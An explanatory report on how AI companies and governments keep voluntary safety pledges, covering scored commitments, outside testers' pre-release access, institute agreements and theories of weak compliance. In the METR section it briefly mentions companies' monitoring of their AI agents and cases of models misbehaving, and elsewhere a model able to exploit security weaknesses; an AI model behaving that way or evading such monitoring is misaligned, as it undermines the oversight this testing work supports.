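In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks for further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Like Mistral, it did some safety work without publishing the rules it was following. There is no sign that either company has published a framework since June, so both are almost two years late on the only promise they made in Seoul that had a deadline. Mistral has meanwhile signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Paris Declaration.

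### The White House commitments

The most systematic scoring of company pledges covers an older, national set of eight commitments, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. A few of the sixteen, such as Cohere, were foreign, but all made their promises to the US government. The results are therefore evidence about how companies treat voluntary pledges in general, and only indirectly about international ones.

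Wang and colleagues scored what each company had published by the end of 2024 against 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of them (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple met 4 (13.3%). The average was about 53%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17% according to the study's abstract. One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

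Companies scored even lower on some individual indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made images and audio, averaging 92.2%, partly because those without models that generate images or audio received full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%. Every company reported what its models could do, but they would have done so anyway because these reports also advertise the models.

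The scores suggest that the commitments attracted companies that already behaved in these ways. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues thought the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members with this kind of work, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. This gap doesn't show that membership helped, since the most safety-minded companies may also be the most likely to join.

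Ten companies signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. The eight that published a framework, as promised at Seoul, averaged 67.5% on the White House scores, while the other two, IBM and Inflection AI, averaged 45%. Companies that kept one set of promises therefore tended to keep the other, but there were exceptions. For example, IBM scored higher than Cohere and Nvidia, which had both published frameworks.

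The main objection to the study is that it measures disclosure rather than compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. The objection is strongest for model weights, because a detailed account of the defences might help a thief. The study responds that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, which suggests that a company can disclose something without giving much away. Meta's zero on weights is particularly hard to interpret because the commitment covered unreleased and proprietary weights, and Meta was letting anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, the model that three institutes tested in the Network's pilot.

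In other places the scoring was too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The scorers had little choice, since nobody had defined what protecting children required. Some promises also suited the companies poorly, because several of the companies mostly don't develop models, and a promise to guard model weights has little effect on a company that has none.

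The scores are also nearly two years old, and a company's position may have changed a lot since then. However, the top of the ranking has been fairly stable. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in both this study and the 2026 index, and the two rank them in the same order except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places.

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they had done on each part and what they had changed because of the commitment. The information about changes would be more useful, because almost everything known about company compliance describes what companies do, with very little about what they would have done without the commitments.

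### Reports to the Hiroshima process

The G7 has a similar reporting scheme, but it does not include a comparison with earlier conduct. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 and added a voluntary questionnaire in February 2025. Companies describe their practices in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes each answer in full.

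Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index are based in G7 countries. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have filed substantive reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have filed nothing. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have also filed nothing, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they are based outside the G7.

Companies did not sign the G7 code the way they signed the White House and Seoul texts, so a company that files no report has not broken a promise. The three companies that filed reports also have the highest overall grades, but filing counts toward those grades as one of the index's 37 indicators.

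A filed report proves that a company spent some staff time on its answers and was willing to publish them online. It also records what the company said on a given date, in response to the same questions as other companies. If a company reports that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, a journalist or a former employee can later compare that claim with what happened. The report cannot prove that the tests took place or were any good.

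## Which outside testers get access to unreleased models?

Governments can hire testers and rent computers for joint testing, but only a developer can give them access to its unreleased model. Granting this pre-deployment access takes staff time and computing power, and the developer risks leaks, delays and unwelcome findings. Access is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix a flaw or withhold the model. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can test it, and the Network's joint exercises have used such models.

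Developers first promised outside testers access to unreleased models at Bletchley. Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models* reported that firms including OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed there to a voluntary scheme that would let safety institutes evaluate new models before release. An evaluation could mean two days of questions through the public interface or weeks of work on a version without safeguards, so the terms of access matter as much as whether testers get it.

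### Degrees of access

In the survey for its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the deepest access they had given any outside tester. It offered five answers, from shallowest to deepest:

1. the ordinary interface, with the filters that the public gets;
2. the same interface with the filters switched off;
3. a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests;
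4. an interface for training the model further, without safety checks;
5. direct access to the model's weights or activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text).

When a model with safeguards refuses a tester's request for help with a weapon, the tester cannot tell whether the model is capable of helping. A helpful-only model, which lacks those safeguards, gives testers a much better idea of what an attacker could get after breaking the safeguards.

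Other terms also affect how useful access is. A developer may offer an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, whose results may not hold for the final model. It may hide the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. It may also limit the number of days and requests. If it logs the testers' prompts, it learns their questions, which makes the same test less reliable next time. It may also insist on approving what the testers publish.

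Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree that their outside evaluators should get adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with enough time and computing power. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if they have already shown that a model is as safe as a comparable one, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

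### Nine companies on the same terms

The table combines the survey answers with evidence from the index's indicator for outside safety testing before release. Both date from the first half of 2026.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only model; chain of thought if needed | 2 to 3 weeks | By testers after company review; excerpts by company; some stay private |
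| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Early versions, with full chain of thought | No answer | By testers after company review; summary by company |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters switched off | 2 to 3 weeks | Summary by company |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and five others | Helpful-only model | No answer | No answer; company summarised Apollo's findings |
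| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own account | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None named | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None named | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None named | – | – | – |

Four of the nine companies named outside testers. None of the four reported access beyond the third step, so as far as the answers show, no outsider could retrain a model or look inside it before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers get.

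Anthropic's row has few entries because it left most of the access questions blank, so its testers may have had more access than the row shows. The UK's AI Security Institute has written that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This is better evidence than a company's own answer because it comes from the recipient, though the institute has an interest in staying on good terms with both companies.

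Meta listed eight organisations, but fewer than eight were independent testers. Four of them (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) worked on biological risks, which included helping to design the tests and interpret the results. Scale AI, which tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, is a poor example of an independent tester because the survey asked about organisations without financial ties to the company, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025.

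OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It listed only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say payment never depends on the findings, but the government institutes are under less pressure to please a client.

The right to publish is weaker than the table may suggest. OpenAI's testers can publish freely about the released model, but they need the company's approval to publish pre-release results, which fall under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into the system card it publishes with each model. Some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and OpenAI gives government testing as an example. METR published a report after OpenAI reviewed it, and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions.

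OpenAI's outside tests finished after most of its staff could already use the model, while Meta's finished before that point. A test that comes after months of internal use cannot prevent harm the model does inside the company during those months. This is a growing concern now that AI agents write much of the companies' code.

Even generous access is of little use if testers don't have time to use it. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because its staff had limited capacity and it was already working on a longer project with OpenAI.

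A related indicator records whether an outside expert checked the company's own dangerous-capability tests. All nine companies are marked "Not Mentioned". METR's review of one part of an Anthropic risk assessment, on automated research, comes close to such a check. In general, though, outsiders test the model, and readers have to trust the company about everything else.

The evidence behind the five empty rows differs. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside test. For the other four companies, the Future of Life Institute found no outside test in public documents, so an unpublished one remains possible. Mistral's row is also out of date, because outside testers examined Large 4 before its weights were released. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore have no documented outside test of any named model before release.

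### Agreements with the British and American institutes

The US institute has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and renegotiated in 2026. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between the institute, then called CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware wrote in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier lab now took part, but Meta was not among the five.

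According to NIST, the agreements allow joint research and testing before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, testers from other government agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement doesn't name these models, set a minimum testing period or require developers to submit every new model. An agreement is therefore evidence that a developer is willing to be tested, but not that testing has happened. xAI may have given access that nobody has disclosed.

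The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News. Its relationship with Google DeepMind is among the better documented. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025), the company agrees to "deepen its work" with the institute. A separate research agreement covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring chains of thought. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says this work builds on two years of collaboration, including model testing.

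The British government does not publish a list of the models it has tested. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders have to piece a list together from company documents and occasional remarks. That list includes Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and is probably incomplete.

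### The White House request

The UK institute depends on American companies, so the US government can interrupt its access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview in which the US government sees the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the preview covers. The White House finished the detailed rules in August, and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that they cover hacking abilities. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not published the rules.

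In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK institute its new model, Mythos 5.1, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That explanation is incomplete, because the UK institute was able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out this difference.

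A likelier reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had reviewed them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request did not stop all testing, since the institute had examined GPT-6 Astra before its release.

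The request may have lasted only weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites the Telegraph as saying that the administration had dropped it by 11 October. Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this.

The episode makes it hard to treat a missing test as a sign that a company is unwilling to give testers access. Anthropic had given the UK institute access to earlier models and may have been following its own government's wishes.

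### METR's access inside four companies

METR got broader access in early 2026 than the survey describes for any single release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also supplied non-public information about:

- how they use AI agents in their own work;
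- how they monitor those agents, and cases in which the models misbehaved;
- the architecture of their models.

One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its agents. Some of the information was the companies' own statements, such as the claim that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A tester would struggle to confirm that claim from the finished model alone.

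In return, METR wrote each company a private report as well as the public one, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). METR relies on donations, although companies have given it free access and usage credits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tells its staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information.

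This is a big step from *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement in which METR described its pre-release work as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements. The new assessment is also tied to a period instead of a product launch, so it can cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. METR still needs each company's consent for access. All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none promised there to open its internal systems, so those commitments probably explain little of METR's access.

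### What reaches the rest of the Network

The only government testers named in the nine companies' documented tests are British and American. The other eight members of the Network therefore depend heavily on what the British and American members share. At the founding meeting in 2024, the members agreed to share results from domestic tests, but only "as appropriate".

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information into three groups to decide what is appropriate to share, based on whether it is a company's property and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

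| Treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for testing and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; detailed test methods; risk forecasts; test results once the model is out |
| Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with one trusted ally | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyberattacks on developers |

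Her reasons for sharing are practical. Common standards spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the most lenient country. Sharing also helps institutes with few staff avoid duplicating each other's work.

Thurnherr's first reason for withholding information is to keep the companies' trust. An institute without legal power to demand a model can lose its access if a developer's secrets leak. National security is another reason, since each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the methods that draw out a dangerous ability in a test could help an attacker do the same. A rival can learn from a result alone which line of research is worth pursuing. She also warns against sharing methods too widely, because ten institutes that use the same test will all miss the same things.

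The case for secrecy is strongest before release and weakens quickly afterwards, when rivals can examine the model themselves. It also depends on the institutes having no power to compel access. Thurnherr concedes that keeping companies happy would matter less if the institutes gained that power. Her proposal treats the UK and the US as equally privileged insiders, but the White House request suggests that the British position is less secure, since an ally can cut off information at its source.

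In practice, the members have shared most in her first group, through joint tests and common guidance. The UK also publishes some of its findings on individual models, so every member can see them at once. After the UK institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. The US institute has shared fewer findings of this kind since the administration banned publication of its assessments.

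Agreements between pairs of countries formally provide for more sharing. The UK's memorandums with the US and Australia both include information sharing. The Australian one covers information about emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to Capital Brief's *Australia and UK governments ink agreement on AI safety and security*, but it is unclear whether that includes unpublished results about named models.

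No public record shows the UK or the US giving the whole Network access to an unreleased model or its test results, though some confidential sharing may have happened without leaving much trace. A member that has only the published summary can learn from it, but cannot check it by repeating the test until the model is released, and even then it usually gets the version with the safeguards on.

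## Why would a government or company sign and then contribute little?

Signatories can contribute little without being reluctant. A Network member that only translates prompts may lack computing power or may have agreed to leave the testing to others, and a company that admits no outside testers may never have promised access. Economists, lawyers, political scientists and sociologists have offered several explanations for low contributions, mostly based on studies of alliances, treaties and bureaucracies. More than one can be true of the same signatory, but they lead to different expectations about who will contribute little and what would change that.

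### Free riding

In the 1960s the larger NATO members spent a larger share of their income on defence than most smaller members, and some people credited this to American moral superiority. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that ordinary self-interest would produce the same pattern.

An alliance supplies its members with a collective good. Once such a good exists, it is hard to exclude a member from it, or an extra member can use it at little extra cost. A published method for testing AI models has both properties. A member that adds to a collective good pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit, so it contributes less than would be best for the group.

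Suppose three members test AI models together, and their total effort is G. Each member's benefit is b × ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of effort adds less benefit than the one before. Each unit a member supplies reduces its own net benefit by 1. The value of b is 6 for the large member, 3 for the medium one and 1 for the small one.

When members have supplied a total of G units, one more is worth b ÷ G to a member, where b is 6 for the large member, 3 for the medium one and 1 for the small one. Each unit costs 1, so the large member wants a total of 6, the medium one 3 and the small one 1. Once the large member has supplied 6, an extra unit is worth only 0.5 to the medium member and about 0.17 to the small one, so neither supplies anything. That unit would still be worth 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, to the group as a whole. The members' combined net benefit is highest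 at a total of 10.

| Benefit minus cost | Large (b = 6) | Medium (b = 3) | Small (b = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone (total effort 6, all from the large member) | 4.75 | 5.38 | 1.79 | 11.92 |
| Total effort 10, whole cost split 60/30/10 | 7.82 | 3.91 | 1.30 | 13.03 |
| Total effort 10, large member pays for the first 6, the last 4 split 60/30/10 | 5.42 | 5.71 | 1.90 | 13.03 |

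When each member decides alone, the medium member pays nothing and ends up better off than the large one. Splitting the whole bill in proportion to benefits raises the group's total, but the medium and small members lose and would probably refuse. If they split only the cost of the extra effort, all three gain. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended sharing marginal costs, the cost of additional units. They found that small NATO members paid relatively more for depots and pipelines, whose costs the allies divided by fixed percentages.

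In their model, a member that gets free protection is in effect richer and may spend some of that gain on more protection, so small members usually still give something, though less than their share.

Free riding in this sense requires no bad faith, and Olson and Zeckhauser thought that lecturing small allies about fairness was inappropriate and useless. If the model is right, it would also be useless in an AI network, because the small member in the example already does what is best for it.

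The figures for AI spending fit the model only loosely. The United States has by far the largest economy in the Network, but it spends a small fraction of what the UK does relative to GDP. Olson and Zeckhauser could answer that a "large" member is one that places a high absolute value on the good, whatever its income, and that the British government simply values AI testing more. That may be true, but if an analyst infers how much a government values testing only from what it spends, the theory can explain any pattern. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of how much each government values AI testing, such as its own risk assessments.

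The simple model also fails to explain Australia, which announced money for an institute when the UK was already spending far more than Australia was ever likely to. The model predicts that Australia would have spent nothing. Private benefits probably explain why it did spend. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that troops Portugal raised for its war in Angola also added to NATO's strength, and that such national motives make allies contribute more. An institute likewise gives its government in-house expertise that no partner can supply. This reasoning leads to the odd conclusion that distrust among allies can help an alliance, because each then has its own reasons to arm.

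### Shallow promises

A signatory can also contribute little because the agreement requires little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties even without the threat of punishment. They compared them to a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier pieces.

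Governments also choose which promises to make. They rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they picked easy promises. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, the Paris Declaration's clause on outside evaluation has a depth of about zero, because it calls for evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

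Deeper commitments are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In one worked model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. A group that can't punish cheating should therefore expect its members to make shallow promises or break deeper ones.

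Downs and colleagues found few deep agreements without enforcement. SALT II, the 1979 American–Soviet arms treaty, reduced the number of launchers but allowed a 50–70% rise in nuclear weapons. In trade and European integration, where promises got steadily deeper, enforcement also got stronger. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude, and that new technology, prices and ideas have probably done more for cooperation than dispute procedures and enforcement combined.

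The argument made by Downs and colleagues fits the G7's AI pledges well, since members got high compliance scores partly for promises that were easy to keep. It fits the Seoul commitments less well, because publishing a framework by a fixed date was new for most of the companies, and the promise not to release a dangerous model was potentially very deep. The companies that later loosened their pledges to pause did what Downs and colleagues would expect when a deep promise is not enforced.

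### Lack of capacity and unclear texts

Downs and colleagues were responding to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which argues that states seldom break treaties on purpose. It says apparent breaches are more often due to ambiguous treaty texts, a lack of capacity to do what was promised, or the time that large changes take. It treats these reasons like defences in court, so there is no violation if the state has acted in good faith and the other parties accept its defence.

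States can also fall short because they lack capacity, as happened under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the member states had fully reported their annual use of these chemicals, as it required. A group of experts found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries without the technical knowledge to collect the data, so it would have been wrong to score them as unwilling.

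Chayes and Chayes also separated promises to do something from promises to refrain. Any state, even a poor one, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur emissions requires laws, inspectors and money. Similarly, a government may be unable to run a large model through thousands of tests, so lack of capacity is a plausible defence for some members of the Network. A company that releases a model above its own danger threshold does not have that defence, because any company can keep a model off the market.

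Vague wording often has a good reason. Negotiators may not agree on anything more precise, or may not know what will be needed. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits members only to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist attack, and the treaty has lasted. Detailed treaties can be unwieldy (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty was the size of a telephone book), and precise rules tend to create loopholes.

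Ambiguous wording protects signatories that don't want to comply as well as those that misunderstand the commitment. Chayes and Chayes describe how international trade rules barred the United States from imposing import quotas, so it got Japanese steelmakers to limit their exports "voluntarily". This complied with the letter of the rules. A company that interprets "sufficient resources" in the Seoul text as whatever it already spends is in a similar position.

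Chayes and Chayes conceded that statistics can neither prove nor disprove their assumption that states generally tend to comply. They adopted it because it draws attention to practical remedies such as training and clearer rules. An analyst who uses it to judge a particular member is assuming that the member tends to comply, which is what the analyst needs to find out.

### Ceremony and expression

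The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations have the same departments and procedures, even when these do little for the work, because having them makes an organisation look modern and responsible. An organisation gains legitimacy and resources by having a personnel office or a research unit, whether or not the unit is effective.

Some organisations keep their formal structure separate from their daily work, because strict inspection would expose the gap between the two. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. These organisations set vague goals, lack data on results, and let inspection become a ritual. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but avoid statistics on cures. Organisations in the same field come to look alike on paper while their practice varies widely.

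Meyer and Rowan wrote about schools, hospitals and firms, so applying their theory to states and AI companies extends it. The theory fits safety frameworks well, since these share many headings but are often vague and differ greatly in content. It fits the Network's joint tests poorly because the institutes published their own disagreements and errors, which an organisation protecting a façade would have had little reason to do.

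Meyer and Rowan don't treat decoupling, the gap between an organization's formal structure and its actual work, as fraud. They argue that people who have publicly committed to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. An institute set up mainly for show could therefore become a working one if it hired committed staff, though they don't claim this usually happens.

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties had better records on average. After she adjusted for other influences, such as wars and economic development, ratification was often associated with worse practice than otherwise expected. She found no treaty whose ratification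 was reliably associated with better practice, although fully democratic countries did somewhat better after ratifying.

Her explanation is that a treaty both binds a government to act and lets it express a position. If others reward the position and nobody checks whether the government acts on it, the government can sign to relieve pressure for costly reforms. It might then change less than it would have without the treaty.

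Hathaway acknowledged other possible explanations. Countries with bad records may be more eager to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007) reached a compatible conclusion using a different approach. It reported growing evidence that human rights law works best in democracies and in countries with active civil society groups, and that it may be failing where abuses are worst.

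Signing alone earns a company a little credit in the AI Safety Index. A more important reward would be a government delaying regulation because companies had promised to act responsibly, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate. California, New York and the EU all regulated frontier developers after the companies had signed at Seoul, which suggests that signing did little to reduce the pressure for regulation there.

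### Do promises change signatories or select them?

Hathaway's caution about who ratifies applies to every comparison between signatories and non-signatories. Suppose ten companies build frontier models, and six of them would publish a safety framework anyway. Those six sign a commitment to publish one, along with two others. One of these two publishes because it signed, and the other never publishes. Seven of the eight signatories then publish and neither non-signatory does, although signing changed what only one company did.

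Seven of the eight signatories (88%) have published, compared with none of the non-signatories. The commitment explains only a small part of this gap, because it changed the conduct of one signatory (13%). The rest comes from selection, since the companies that were going to publish anyway also signed.

Political scientists have debated this question using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that, after she controlled for the obvious reasons to restrict payments, accepting Article VIII still had a significant influence on whether governments did so. Hathaway contrasts this with human rights treaties and notes that information about compliance with Article VIII is easy to get.

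von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that controlling for the obvious reasons wasn't enough. A government might accept Article VIII because of something no dataset records, such as a finance minister's firm belief in open markets, and this would also make it less likely to restrict payments. Once she allowed for such hidden causes, she found that the commitment itself had little power to constrain. On this view the treaty works as a screen that sorts countries by what they already intend to do.

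Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a serious problem but rejected von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening doesn't disprove constraint. They used matching, which compared countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, and got results close to the original ones. But matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and von Stein's objection was about those they can't. Her method has a weakness too, because it relies on statistical assumptions about causes that nobody has observed.

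The problem is worse for AI commitments. The IMF debate drew on decades of data from many countries, whereas the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories and one dated promise. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* reports that human rights scholars, who have far more data, still debate whether the major agreements have had any effect, and it describes a turn to experiments for this reason. Nobody could randomly assign governments to a testing network, but the Network could draw lots to decide which members get a training programme or free computing time first, and then compare what they do.

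A commitment that only screens, attracting those who would have acted anyway without changing what they do, still has some use because outsiders can learn something about a signatory from its signature. It loses that use when signing is so easy that companies with no intention of acting sign too.

### For and against thin participation

One reason to keep a member that contributes little is language coverage. A member that supplies only translators can improve a test in a way the leading institutes cannot, as the Canadian reviewers did with the Cantonese copyright prompt. The value of a contribution depends on whether anyone else could have made it, so a few days from a Kiswahili speaker may be worth more than another week from a British engineer.

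Legitimacy is a second reason. A standard for AI testing that a few rich countries wrote will probably carry less weight elsewhere than one that Kenya helped to write. This holds only if small members have some influence over the standard. If they only annotate answers under rules others set, outsiders may reasonably see their membership as symbolic.

Chayes and Chayes also note that ministries have to work out what they want when they prepare for a negotiation, and sometimes discover interests they didn't know they had. Joining a testing network can have the same effect within a government. An official who has to report on a joint test needs to find out what it measured, and may then ask for a budget.

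Groups that want wide membership often start with light requirements and tighten them later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required its parties only to cooperate on research and information, within their means. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out entirely by the same year. A European convention on air pollution began with a general promise to cooperate in 1979, and its first limits on sulphur followed in 1985.

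Downs and colleagues read the ozone case differently. They cite economists who argued that the Protocol mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they add that most of the cuts came before ratification. Both readings could be partly right, since a government may find it easier to prepare for cuts while it is negotiating them. In their other, less ambiguous example, Mediterranean countries reached agreement on a plan against pollution by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

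Critics of nominal participation can also use Hathaway's argument that easy membership gives a government credit it hasn't earned and so removes a reason to do more. Downs and colleagues suggest that wide membership may keep promises shallow, because the group has to settle for what its least willing member will accept, and that a few committed members might get further alone. They did not claim to know whether states must choose between deep commitments and wide membership.

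The disagreement is about whether weak commitments become stronger over time. Three years have passed since the Bletchley summit, which is longer than the ozone parties took to agree on their first cuts but shorter than the air pollution parties took. The wording on publishing test results has become firmer, but the texts still contain no sums of money, and four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause. So far, easy terms have attracted many signatories, but their obligations have not clearly increased.

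### Telling the explanations apart

Another explanation, drawn from the Network's own records, is that members may have divided the work, so that a member does little of one job because it does more of another. All seven explanations can produce the same low figure in a table of contributions, so to tell them apart an analyst has to look at what happens when circumstances change.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
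|---|---|---|
| Free riding | The member does less when others do more, and pays when all members share the cost of extra work | It keeps up its effort when a richer member expands |
| Shallow promise | It keeps its promise while its budget and conduct follow their earlier trend | Its spending or conduct changes sharply after it signs |
| Lack of capacity | It does more once it gets money, computing power or training | It leaves free resources unused |
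| Unclear text | Its conduct changes once the parties agree on what the text requires | Nothing changes after the clarification |
| Ceremony | It has an institute or a framework, publishes few results and avoids inspection | It publishes its own errors and lets outsiders check its work |
| Expression | It signs when it is under pressure, and then drops costlier plans | It adopts stricter rules after signing |
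| Division of labour | It does a different job, which the members agreed on beforehand | It has no other job, or did not choose the one it has |

The British government's extra £120 million makes it possible to test whether other members are free riding. Free riders' budgets should stall or shrink as the UK's grows. The test will take several years of budget data, and spending could also fall for other reasons, such as general budget cuts.

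Lack of capacity is easier to test because the Network can change it. If its richer members gave Kenya's team a year of computing time and direct access to the models, and the team then ran its own tests, that would show that capacity had been the obstacle. If the team didn't use these resources, it might still lack engineers, so the offer should include training. A similar offer would reveal little about the United States, which already has the money and computers. What Congress and the White House decided when officials asked for more resources is more useful evidence about the American institute.

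Companies need a different test, because lack of capacity is a weak excuse for not publishing a framework. An analyst could ask each Seoul signatory without one whether it thinks the promise still applies to it. If a company says it no longer builds frontier models, it is relying on unclear wording, which the other signatories could resolve by defining who is covered. If it accepts that the promise applies and still publishes nothing, it has no innocent explanation for failing to do so.

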